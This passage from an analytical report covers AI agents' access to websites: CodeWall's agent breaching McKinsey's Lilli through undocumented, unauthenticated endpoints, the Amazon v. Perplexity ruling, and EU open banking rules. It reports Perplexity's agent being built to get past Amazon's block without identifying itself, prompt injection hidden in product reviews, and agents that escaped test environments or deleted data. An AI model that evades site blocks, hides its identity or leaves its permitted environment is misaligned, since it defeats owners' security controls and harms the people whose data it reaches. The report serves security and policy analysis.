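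McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), dated 11 March, confirms a vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. McKinsey's investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

The day after CodeWall's post, the security analyst Edward Kiledjian, who had no part in the test, published *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform. Here's what holds up* (2026). He considers the vulnerability credible but the scope of the damage "not fully evidenced". CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of what the agent had retrieved. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* includes a response from an anonymous source close to McKinsey.

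| CodeWall's claim | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent had full access within two hours | Kiledjian finds this plausible but says the post has too little technical detail to support it |
| The agent could reach 46.5 million messages | Kiledjian says the figure might count messages retrieved or only rows in the database |
| The agent could reach 728,000 files | The person close to McKinsey says the agent saw a list of names, and the files were elsewhere and never at risk |
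| Changed instructions would leave no trace in the logs | Kiledjian says this depends on what the company records |

Kiledjian distinguishes between what an agent could have reached, what it read and what it copied. CodeWall's figures mostly describe what the agent could have reached, while McKinsey's statement is about what somebody read, so both could be right.

The two accounts may still conflict over the search histories. McKinsey's statement covers only client information, but a consultant's searches could easily mention a client. McKinsey's finding also depends on how much Lilli's logs recorded, and neither side has published any logs.

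Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had proofread and amended his post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, they had a chance to correct its figures, but McKinsey's statement doesn't endorse those figures. CodeWall also has a reason to make the test sound impressive, since it sells automated security testing and used the post to invite customers to get in touch. Price told the Financial Times that he was CodeWall's only employee.

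### Whether a disclosure policy gives permission

Many companies publish a disclosure policy, which tells outside researchers how to report security flaws and often what they may test. CodeWall relied on McKinsey's policy, and Price said that following it counted, "in our view", as explicit authorization to test within its guidelines. He also asked McKinsey for safe harbor, an assurance against legal action, when he reported the flaws.

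Kiledjian replies that a disclosure policy "is not blanket authorization to enumerate a production database". He could find no confirmation that McKinsey's policy covered Lilli's production systems. Even if it did, a tester can usually confirm a flaw like this with one or two records, without counting the rest. CodeWall's large figures are therefore some evidence against its claim to have stayed within the minimum, unless it got them from summary information.

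He also objects to letting an agent choose whom to attack, even from a list of organisations with disclosure policies. These policies differ in what they cover, and an agent that misreads one could break into a system its owner had excluded. CodeWall told the Financial Times that its agent automatically stopped trying to access files and reported the problems once it had found them. This limit is useful, but it takes effect only after the agent has gained access.

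Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, describes a similar dispute from October 2026. The startup Cathedral said its agents had entered Anthropic's systems through third-party business software. Anthropic confirmed limited access but accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its testing programme.

### What the documentation contributed

McKinsey built Lilli for its own staff and had no obvious reason to describe its API to outsiders. Some programming frameworks generate a documentation page from a program's code and put it at a standard address unless a developer turns this off. That may have happened here, but neither company has explained why the page was public.

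The page saved the agent from having to find more than 200 addresses itself. This probably helped an outsider's agent more than it would have helped an employee's. An agent that can log in can discover endpoints by recording the site's traffic, as Unbrowse does, but CodeWall's agent had no login, so it couldn't record the requests that Lilli's pages make.

The documentation may also have shown what each request had to contain. In Peng's experiment, an agent given only the endpoints' addresses failed mainly where it couldn't guess the required fields. CodeWall doesn't say how detailed Lilli's documentation was, or how long the agent would have needed without it.

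The endpoint would have been vulnerable even without the page. It accepted requests from anyone, and the agent identified the SQL injection from error messages. In Peng's terms, the endpoint was already accessible because it had no login check, and the documentation made it discoverable.

### Another company's assistant

After the news about McKinsey, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of the consultancy Security Research Labs (SRLabs) reviewed an AI assistant that another large company had put on the internet. Their paper, *We don't need to hack your AI Agent to hack your AI*, doesn't name the company. They did the work without an agent, and their way in didn't start from documentation.

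They started with the code of the assistant's web page. A file that every visitor downloaded contained the address of the backend, the server behind the page.

That server was running in debug mode, which helps programmers find faults during development. When an error occurs in this mode, the server returns a page with details of the program's inner workings. The page the SRLabs team received listed every endpoint, including undocumented ones, and contained the administrator's username and password.

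With the password, the team could read every conversation, delete accounts and change how the assistant behaved. The administration pages also displayed tokens that the company's Microsoft login service had issued to users. One of these let the team look up people in a directory with millions of employee accounts. SRLabs reported the problems, and the company fixed them.

Some of Lilli's endpoints did not require a login, whereas the administration pages in this case did. The SRLabs team logged in with a valid password, and the server then allowed it to do everything an administrator may do, much as Railway's server accepted a valid token from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. Checking every caller's identity would not have been enough here, because the server was exposing the credentials needed to pass the check.

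### Whether to hide the documentation

McKinsey blocked public access to Lilli's documentation on 2 March, the same day that, according to CodeWall, it patched all the unauthenticated endpoints. Blocking access was sensible because Lilli has no outside developers who need the documentation, and McKinsey's own developers can read it after logging in.

Hiding a list of endpoints makes an attacker spend more time and resources searching. Someone trying thousands of companies may move on to an easier one. The delay also helps in the days between learning about a flaw and fixing it, because fewer callers know the address.

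But an outsider may have other ways to find the address. SRLabs found it in the page's code and then got the rest of the list from the server. Agents also look for such lists without being told to, as some did in Peng's experiment by requesting a product's specification file. A company that leaves the endpoint open is relying on all of these searches to fail.

Agents also make the delay cheaper to overcome. If hiding Lilli's documentation had made CodeWall's test ten times as expensive, the test would have cost $200 instead of $20, which is still very little for access to a consulting firm's internal conversations. Hiding the documentation can even make a company less safe if its managers treat this as a fix and put off protecting the endpoints.

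If a product has outside customers, hiding its documentation also hurts honest developers, who need to know how the API works and whose agents may fail at new operations without instructions. A payment company like Stripe can hardly keep its API secret from the businesses that use it, so it has to secure its endpoints against people who know exactly where they are.

The Lilli case gives little support to the argument that publishing API documentation leads more people to look at the API and report its flaws. The SQL injection flaw went unreported for more than two years, although nobody has said how much of that time the documentation was public.

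These two cases can't show how much hiding documentation slows an agent down. Nobody repeated the Lilli test without the documentation, and the SRLabs review involved a different flaw and human testers. Security companies also tend to publish the tests that succeed, so the cases don't show how often such a search fails. Still, an endpoint without a login check will accept a stranger's request however the stranger found it, and the SRLabs review shows that at least one server's endpoints were easy to find without published documentation.

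### Listing every endpoint

A company can't protect an endpoint it has forgotten about, so it needs an inventory of all its endpoints that records what each one does, who may call it and which team looks after it. The company can compile it from source code and, as APISENSOR does, from recorded traffic. The company can then send each endpoint a harmless request without logging in and see which ones accept it.

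The invoicing company's results might look like this:

| Endpoint | Who should be able to call it | Result without a login |
|---|---|---|
| `/login` | Anyone | Accepted, as intended |
| `/v1/customers/4182` | Programs with a token | Refused |
| `/internal/remove-customer` | Logged-in staff | Refused |
| `/internal/old-search` | Nobody, since no page uses it now | Accepted, so the company should remove it |

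Some endpoints have to work without a login, including the one for logging in, so a few of Lilli's 22 unprotected endpoints may have been intentional. With an inventory, someone would have had to give a reason for each. The inventory would not necessarily have revealed the SQL injection, because finding that requires a separate test of how the server handles the contents of requests.

The list should also include test copies of the software. McKinsey took Lilli's development environment offline as part of its repairs. A test copy can have the same flaws as the real system, and developers may protect it less carefully because customers don't use it. The company also has to repeat the check whenever it changes the software, since any release can add a new endpoint.

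### Requiring a login by default

A server can require authentication for every endpoint unless a developer has marked that endpoint as open. This changes what happens when somebody forgets.

Suppose the invoicing company's developers write 200 endpoints and forget the login setting on 22 of them. If endpoints are open by default, those 22 will accept requests from anyone on the internet, and nobody is likely to notice because the program works normally for its users. If endpoints are closed by default, those 22 will require a login. At worst, a page that should be public stops working, and customers soon tell the company.

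This default would have kept CodeWall's agent away from the endpoint with the SQL injection, unless a developer had deliberately opened it. But the flaw would have remained, and anyone with a Lilli account could have used it, as could an agent working in an employee's logged-in browser. McKinsey still had to fix how the server handled requests and make it check whether each caller was entitled to the records they asked for.

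In the SRLabs case, the company also had to turn off debug mode and change the administrator's password. The administration pages did not require a second login step, such as a code from a phone. Requiring one would have made the leaked password much less useful.

### Keeping two specifications

The invoicing company could also keep two machine-readable specifications. The public one would list the operations for outside developers, such as `DELETE /v1/customers/4182`. The internal one would list everything, including `/internal/remove-customer`, and the server would show it only to logged-in staff. A tool like Lilli, which has no outside developers, would have no public specification.

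Two files that people maintain by hand soon stop matching the software. Generating both from the same source code is safer, with each endpoint labeled as public or internal. An endpoint with no label should go only into the internal file, so that a developer who forgets the label doesn't publish the endpoint.

The server still has to make the same checks on public and internal endpoints. The company can still give the complete file to the security testers it hires, so they would start with at least as much information as CodeWall's agent found on the open internet.

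## Amazon v. Perplexity: who decides whether an agent may use a website

CodeWall's agent got into Lilli without a login. The assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, instead shops on Amazon through the accounts of customers who have logged in and asked for its help, but Amazon has told Perplexity to keep it out.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, ruled that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken the main US law against hacking, because the customers were the ones using Amazon's computers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how that law applies to AI agents.

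### How Comet's assistant uses Amazon

The ruling depends on which computer contacts Amazon. Suppose a customer who is logged in to Amazon asks the assistant to find a desk lamp:

1. The assistant takes a screenshot of the browser on the customer's computer and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. Those servers analyse the picture and send back an instruction, such as typing "desk lamp" into the search box.
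3. The browser on the customer's computer carries out the instruction and contacts Amazon, using the customer's login.
4. Amazon returns a page, and the assistant takes the next screenshot.

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant, which "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity. Perplexity's servers send the assistant instructions for navigating the site but never contact Amazon's servers directly.

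Browsers usually send each website a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. The assistant's requests therefore looked to Amazon much like the customer's own.

### From a warning to an injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. The following account comes from Amazon's complaint, as summarised by PPC Land, a marketing news site. On 19 August 2025, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version designed to get past it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, and on 31 October it sent a formal demand to stop.

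Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. The CFAA, passed in 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or exceeding the authorization one has. It carries criminal penalties, and victims can also sue under it. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing. Amazon argued that trespassing with code was no more lawful than trespassing with a lockpick. Perplexity said Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition.

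On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial when the judge thinks the plaintiff will probably win. The judge found that Amazon hadn't authorized Perplexity's access and that the customers' permission made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The order never took effect. About a week later, the Ninth Circuit put it on hold while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

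### The precedent that favoured Amazon

Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit itself decided in 2016. Power Ventures used Facebook through the accounts of people who had voluntarily shared their login details, and it continued after Facebook demanded that it stop. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, explains that the court held that Facebook could revoke Power Ventures' access regardless of what the users wanted, and that continuing after the demand was unauthorized access under the CFAA.

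Perplexity's situation looks very similar. The customers agreed, Amazon refused, and Perplexity carried on after a formal demand to stop. If the only question had been whether Amazon authorized Perplexity, Amazon would probably have won again.

### Who "accessed" Amazon's computers

The Ninth Circuit instead asked first whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. It wrote that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

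In the legal sense, only a person, not a tool, can access a computer. The court concluded that the person who accessed Amazon's computers was the customer, whose browser sent every request. Since Perplexity hadn't accessed them, the court didn't need to decide whether Perplexity had permission. It rejected the California claim for the same reason, because that law also concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

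Several earlier cases bear on this reasoning:

| Case | What the court held | How it bears on Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) | Facebook could revoke a company's access despite its users' consent | The court had assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's servers, without examining the point |
| *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) | People who may see certain information don't break the CFAA by obtaining it for an improper purpose | Supports a narrow reading of the law |
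| *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) | Collecting publicly available data isn't access "without authorization" | Also supports a narrow reading, though Amazon accounts aren't public |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | A browser extension didn't access Meta's servers by collecting data they had already sent to the user | Comet's assistant does more, but Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's either |

*Van Buren* and *hiQ* don't settle *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Van Buren was a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money in a database he was allowed to use, so nobody doubted who had accessed it. *hiQ* involved LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view, while Comet's assistant works behind a customer's login. Ropes & Gray see the ruling as continuing the courts' caution in those two cases about stretching a hacking law to cover ordinary computer use.

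The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminals merely for using an AI-assisted browser. It sided with Perplexity on the remaining considerations for an injunction. A ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

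### What the court left undecided

The court ruled only on the injunction. It judged how likely Amazon was to win, not whether Perplexity had broken the law, and sent the case back to the district court. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Its conclusion covers the use of Amazon by Perplexity's assistant, on the evidence available in August.

The appeal left several questions unresolved, according to HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence for lawyers. Both computer-access claims continued in the district court. The judges didn't consider a separate fraud provision of the CFAA because Amazon hadn't pressed it in the appeal. They also didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence and trespass. They wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access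 through its terms of service.

The ruling removed an order that would have banned Perplexity's assistant, but it didn't give Perplexity a right to access Amazon's site or require Amazon to serve the assistant's requests.

### Amazon's case for controlling its own site

A shop that stores customers' cards and addresses has to distinguish those customers from thieves who have their passwords. One possible warning sign is an account that suddenly starts to behave like a program, but this sign is less useful when legitimate agents also use customers' accounts without identifying themselves. In its October letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of "intentionally evading" identification and so interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks.

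In the letter, Amazon also objects to Perplexity's terms, which it says let Perplexity collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for data security. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that Comet stores login details only on the customer's device. That addresses passwords but not shopping histories, because the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, and a screenshot of an order page can show what somebody bought and where they live.

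Amazon could add that its product pages contain text written by outside sellers and reviewers, some of whom might try to manipulate an agent. A hidden instruction in a review could lead the assistant to order the wrong lamp. Amazon would then have to handle the return, although it never agreed to let the assistant use its site.

When Amazon asked the court to reconsider, it made the broader argument that the decision weakened owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). It also said website owners were best placed to guard against agents' mistakes. This last argument is a good one when only the owner's server can enforce a limit, as with Railway's deletions.

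### Why agents might not want to identify themselves

The security argument is a stronger case for requiring agents to identify themselves than for banning them. If Comet identified its assistant to Amazon, Amazon could record the assistant's actions separately, cap what it spends or ask the customer to approve each order.

If the assistant identified itself, Amazon could also use that information to block it, which is what Amazon wanted to do. An agent that identifies itself may therefore be less useful to its owner than one that hides its identity. European banking law addresses this problem by requiring licensed outside apps to identify themselves and banks to give them access. Amazon has no similar duty to give shopping agents access.

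A user-agent string is also weak evidence of identity, because any program can send any string. An agent could copy Comet's string to get Comet's privileges, or an ordinary browser's to avoid detection. Reliable identification would need something harder to copy, such as a token that Amazon issues to the agent's developer.

### Perplexity's case for the customer's choice of tools

The customer is entitled to use the account, order the lamp and choose a browser. In Perplexity's view, the assistant is part of that browser, so Amazon has no more say over it than over the rest of the program. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity's opening brief argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users choose to install.

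The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which was also filed on behalf of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. After the ruling, the EFF called it legally and technically correct because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

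Kerr (2026), a legal scholar of computer crime, described the issue as whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime if it keeps serving Amazon's customers after Amazon tells it to stay away. If so, a website could make a browser feature potentially criminal by sending its maker a letter. It could do this to features that block advertisements or compare prices, which explains why a browser maker like Mozilla would care about the case.

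Perplexity also has a plausible argument about competition. It says Amazon wants to keep showing customers ads and sponsored results, which are worth little if an agent ignores them. By the time of the lawsuit, Amazon had its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys products from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land. Amazon's chief executive had also told investors that it was talking to possible outside partners. Amazon therefore objects only to shopping agents it hasn't approved.

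These commercial motives don't make the security concerns false. Customers' freedom to choose a tool also doesn't explain why Perplexity should hide that tool from the site. If Amazon's account of August 2025 is right, Perplexity saw a barrier meant for its product and had a way around it within a day, and the customer's right to shop is a weaker defence of that than of using an agent at all.

### Critics of the ruling

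McCarthy, a lawyer who had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort", welcomes the appeals court decision that replaced it. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, has more doubts. He compares the case with one from 2007, in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. He asks whether, under the appeals court's reasoning, Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers.

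The ruling gives courts a reason to examine closely what a developer does to help its users. Goldman expects that at some "undefined and currently invisible line" the developer will count as the one accessing the website, and that drawing the line case by case will lead to inconsistent results and high legal costs. He also points out that clearing Perplexity may leave its customers open to liability, because a court has now said that they accessed Amazon.

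The test can't depend only on which computer contacts the website. A criminal can use thousands of infected home computers to attack a website without contacting it directly, and nobody would blame the computers' owners. Comet's users differ because they installed the browser and asked for the lamp. Their request matters at least as much to the argument as the route the data took.

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer could be seen as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report republished by Stockopedia. On that view, the case would resemble *Power Ventures*. The view isn't obviously wrong, because Perplexity does choose how to move through the site once the customer has made a request.

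### Contract claims and technical blocks since August

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The ruling depends on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so evidence of direct contact would undermine it.

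Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use stored passwords without seeing them. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a larger fight over who controls the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

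People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Constantin observes that both the block and the new complaint rely on contract law rather than hacking law. This fits the August ruling, which treats the customer as the one using the site and leaves Amazon's terms in force.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ shows that a contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. Ropes & Gray note that after hiQ's success under the CFAA, the district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. But hiQ was itself a party to the agreement it breached. If Amazon's customers agreed to its conditions and Perplexity did not, Amazon may find it easier to bring a contract claim against the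 customers than against Perplexity, though few retailers want to sue their customers.

### What the ruling means for interface design

Suppose the invoicing company offers no API and forbids agents in its terms. The bookkeeper uses one anyway. Whether the agent's developer has a problem under the CFAA may depend on where the agent runs:

| How the agent works | Whose computer contacts the invoicing company | Developer's likely position under the CFAA |
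|---|---|---|
| A browser on the bookkeeper's computer follows instructions from the developer's servers, as Comet does | The bookkeeper's | Probably no access by the developer |
| A browser in the developer's data centre uses the bookkeeper's login | The developer's | Undecided, and closer to *Power Ventures* |
| The company later offers an API and issues the developer a token | Usually the developer's | Access with permission, within the token's scope |

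So a missing API and a ban in the website's terms may not be enough to make the first arrangement a federal computer crime. Ropes & Gray advise developers that designs like this are less likely to raise CFAA concerns, but warn them not to treat the ruling as general permission. The reasoning might also help Unbrowse, because it runs on the user's computer, but no court has considered Unbrowse.

The advice has mixed effects on safety. If the agent runs in a local browser, the customer's password can stay on the customer's computer, but the website can't easily tell the agent from the customer. A developer that contacts the site from its own servers would be easier to recognise and limit, but it takes a greater legal risk if the site's owner objects.

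The ruling doesn't restrict technical blocking. Ropes & Gray recommends measures such as bot detection and rate limits. The firm also reads *Van Buren* as giving owners the most protection when data is behind a technical gate, such as a login. Comet logs in to Amazon with the customer's own password, so the login was already open to the customer, but the August barrier was aimed specifically at the agent. The Ninth Circuit considered only who had access, so it didn't decide whether getting past such a barrier is unlawful.

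Blocks that depend on recognising agents will also keep failing as agents change. Checking the operation itself is more dependable. For example, Amazon could require approval on the customer's phone before sending an expensive order to a new address, whether a person, an approved agent or a disguised agent placed it.

A website owner that wants more control over agents could also offer them a documented API on better terms than its ordinary pages, such as a token that lets an agent search and fill a basket but not pay. The ruling makes this option somewhat more attractive, because the threat of a CFAA claim is now less likely to keep agents off the ordinary pages. Amazon has so far preferred to block agents.

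### An agent that goes where no user sent it

The court could identify the customer as the person who accessed Amazon because the customer had asked for something on the site. The same reasoning probably applies if the customer asks for the cheapest lamp without naming a shop and the assistant chooses Amazon. HaystackID writes that the court accepted that more autonomous designs could present different facts.

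This reasoning works less well for an agent like the one at PocketOS. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to compare the prices of printer paper, and the agent finds a former supplier's password in an old file and logs in to the supplier's private system. Her computer made the contact, but she didn't ask for it or know about it. The agent isn't a person under the ruling, and its developer didn't choose the supplier. The CFAA covers only intentional access, so it is possible that nobody committed the offence, even though the agent entered a private system without permission. Judge John Hinderaker asked "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" at the June hearing.

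When an AI company tests an agent on its own computers, there is no outside user to whom a court could attribute the agent's access. If the agent escapes and enters another firm's system, the access comes from the company's own machines, so it is easier to attribute to the company than in Perplexity's case. Intent would still be hard to prove if the company had tried to contain the agent. The other firm might have a better chance with a negligence claim, which would depend on whether the company took reasonable care.

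Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request information from AI companies, evaluate their models and fine them. It reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that left test environments.

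## Open banking: replacing shared passwords with required APIs

European banks have less freedom to refuse outside software than Amazon, which has no legal duty to serve shopping agents. When a customer wants a licensed app to read her bank account or make a payment from it, the bank usually has to give the app access through an interface it documents for outside programs. This arrangement, called open banking, is the clearest example of lawmakers moving outside software from screens made for people to an API.

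### Giving an app the bank password

Suppose a customer wants a budgeting app to show how much she spends on food. Without an API, the app asks for her online banking password. Its servers then log in as her and copy her balance and payments from the bank's web pages. This is called screen scraping. To the bank, it looks like an ordinary login by the customer.

When a customer gives an app her bank password so it can read one account, the app can also reach her savings, her personal details and the form for sending money. The bank may ask for a code from her phone before it sends a payment, which protects her money, but the app can still see her private information. She also has to trust the app's maker to store her password safely.

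With an API, a bank can give an app a token that only lets it read one account, so the customer doesn't have to share her password. A thief who steals the token can see her spending but can't move her money, and she can cancel the token without changing her password.

### What European banks have to provide

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, gave two kinds of outside service access to bank accounts. Account information services, such as budgeting apps, read accounts. Payment initiation services start payments, for example when someone pays a shop directly from a bank account. Neither kind of service needs a contract with the bank.

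Delegated Regulation 2018/389 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) sets out the technical rules, most of which have applied since September 2019. A bank can either build a dedicated interface, in practice an API, or let outside services use the same interface as its customers, provided the services can identify themselves.

The bank has to document the interface and give the full documentation for free to firms that have a licence or have applied for one. The public gets only a summary. Except in emergencies, the bank must announce technical changes at least three months ahead. No one has to give this notice to an agent using an undocumented endpoint. The bank also has to provide a test version that contains no sensitive data.

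Open banking rules make parity, which Peng would like to be a design principle, a legal duty with a much narrower scope. A bank's dedicated interface must be as available and as fast as the one its customers use. The bank must also give an account information service the same information about the chosen accounts that the customer sees, except for sensitive payment data. The duty covers only payment accounts, so a budgeting app has no right under these rules to see the customer's mortgage.

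### How the bank recognises an app

Outside services identify themselves with a certificate, a digital document that an approved issuer signs and that other programs can't use without the holder's secret key. A certificate is much harder to fake than the text a browser sends to identify itself. It lists the firm's authorisation number, its role and the national authority that supervises it.

For the budgeting app, the process works roughly like this:

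1. The app presents its certificate, and the bank checks that the firm may provide account information.
2. The app asks the bank to start authentication, and the customer proves who she is by one of the bank's usual methods.
3. The app requests information about the accounts she has chosen.
4. The bank returns the information and logs the session under its own identifier.

When the customer isn't using the app, it can fetch her data up to four times in 24 hours, unless she and the bank agree to more.

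Under these rules, an app may still pass on a customer's password, because the regulation lists stopping outside services from using customers' login details as a possible illegal obstacle. The app's staff must never be able to read the password, and the bank now knows that an app is using it and which firm is responsible.

Authentication shows the bank that the customer was present, but the bank largely has to trust the app about what she agreed to. Under the regulation, additional checks of her consent can also count as an obstacle. The bank has some reason to trust a licensed firm, which could lose its licence for lying about her consent.

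### When the API stops working

A budgeting app that depends on one API stops working when the API fails, so the regulation includes a fallback. If five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds, the app may presume that the API is down and use the bank's customer interface until the bank repairs the API.

An app using this route must still be identifiable, log the data it accesses and, if its supervisor asks, justify using the route. Zhu and Cai recommend similar requirements for agents that switch between structured calls and the screen.

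The fallback also requires a bank to maintain a second way in. Supervisors can exempt a bank from this requirement if its dedicated interface meets the performance rules, has passed testing, has been in wide use for at least three months and gets prompt repairs. If the interface then falls short for more than two weeks, the supervisor must withdraw the exemption, and the bank has at most two months to build the fallback. A bank that wants to close the screen route therefore has a good reason to keep its API working.

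### The new European regulation

Negotiators from the European Parliament and the Council have agreed to replace these rules with a new Payment Services Regulation and a third Payment Services Directive, according to Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Agence Europe's *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that Parliament's economic committee approved the November 2025 agreement on 5 May 2026, with formal adoption still to come. The new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to Huertas, Schwerdtfeger and Schmidt's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward*.

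The agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, makes the API the normal route and drops the general fallback.

| | Rules since 2019 | Agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Route for outside services | Dedicated interface or the customer's own | Dedicated interface, with narrow exceptions |
| If the dedicated interface fails | Use the customer's interface, unless the bank is exempt | Normally wait while the bank restores it |
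| Notice of technical changes | 3 months | 2 months |
| Customer's overview of access | Not required | Dashboard at the bank |

The dashboard will show which firms have continuing access to which accounts, for what purpose and until when, and the dates they used it. The customer can withdraw access there at any time. The firm must then stop using the data immediately, but it must wait 48 hours before deleting it so that the customer can restore access within that time if she withdrew it by mistake.

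Dropping the fallback removes a route that was harder to control, but when a bank's API fails, its customers' apps fail too. To limit this, the new text requires banks to make repairs quickly and schedule most maintenance between midnight and 6 a.m.

The text also says that screen scraping should never happen, and defines it as access "without proper identification". This definition depends only on whether an app identifies itself, so it would cover an app that called the bank's internal endpoints with a customer's cookie and didn't identify itself, but not one that used the bank's web pages under its own name.

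### Obstacles and missing measurements

Requiring banks to offer an API doesn't guarantee a good one. A bank may want customers to use its own app, and it gains little from helping a competitor. In its text, the Council of the EU acknowledges that outside services still face "many unjustified obstacles", years after the 2018 regulation prohibited them. It also acknowledges that banks and supervisors remain unsure what counts as an unjustified obstacle.

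The new regulation lists examples of restrictions that banks may not impose, drawing on work by the European Banking Authority. Banks may not make customers authenticate more often through an outside service than they would directly with the bank, or offer outside services only some of the login methods. They also may not limit payments made through these services to the customer's saved payees, unless the bank's own site has the same limit. The list suggests that some APIs let customers do less than the banks' own sites did, though it doesn't show how many.

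According to the agreed text, a "data gap" also makes it hard to measure effectively how many people use open banking in the EU. Banks already have to publish quarterly statistics on the availability and performance of both their dedicated interfaces and the interfaces their customers use. The new rules define performance more precisely, as the share of requests that succeed, and the European Banking Authority will draft standards for the statistics.

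Showing whether accounts became safer would require comparing how often criminals misused them through shared passwords before the change and through licensed services afterwards. Even perfect availability figures can't replace that comparison. Security is the stated reason for requiring a dedicated interface in the EU texts, but they include no such comparison. A read-only token clearly gives a thief less access than a password does, so some benefit is very likely, but its size is unknown. The same EU regulation also tightened authentication rules, which would make the API's effect hard to separate.

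### The American rule and its reconsideration

In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalised a rule to implement that right. The rule would require institutions with more than $850 million in assets to provide certain data when an authorised third party requests it, according to America's Credit Unions' *CFPB seeks input to revise open banking rule*.

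Forcht Bank challenged the rule in a Kentucky court the same month. After the change of administration, the CFPB asked the court to throw out its own rule. In July 2025 it decided to rewrite the rule instead, according to Cooley's *CFPB Reconsiders Section 1033 Rule*. In August, American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees* reported that the lawsuit was on hold but the rule remained law, with compliance due from mid-2026. In October the court barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency had finished reconsidering it.

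The rewrite has been slow. In January 2026 the CFPB dropped a plan for a quick interim rule and chose the full process with public comments, according to CU Times' *CFPB shifts to full rulemaking for Section 1033 rewrite* (2026). By early August it had sent a proposal to the White House for review, but the contents weren't yet public, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026).

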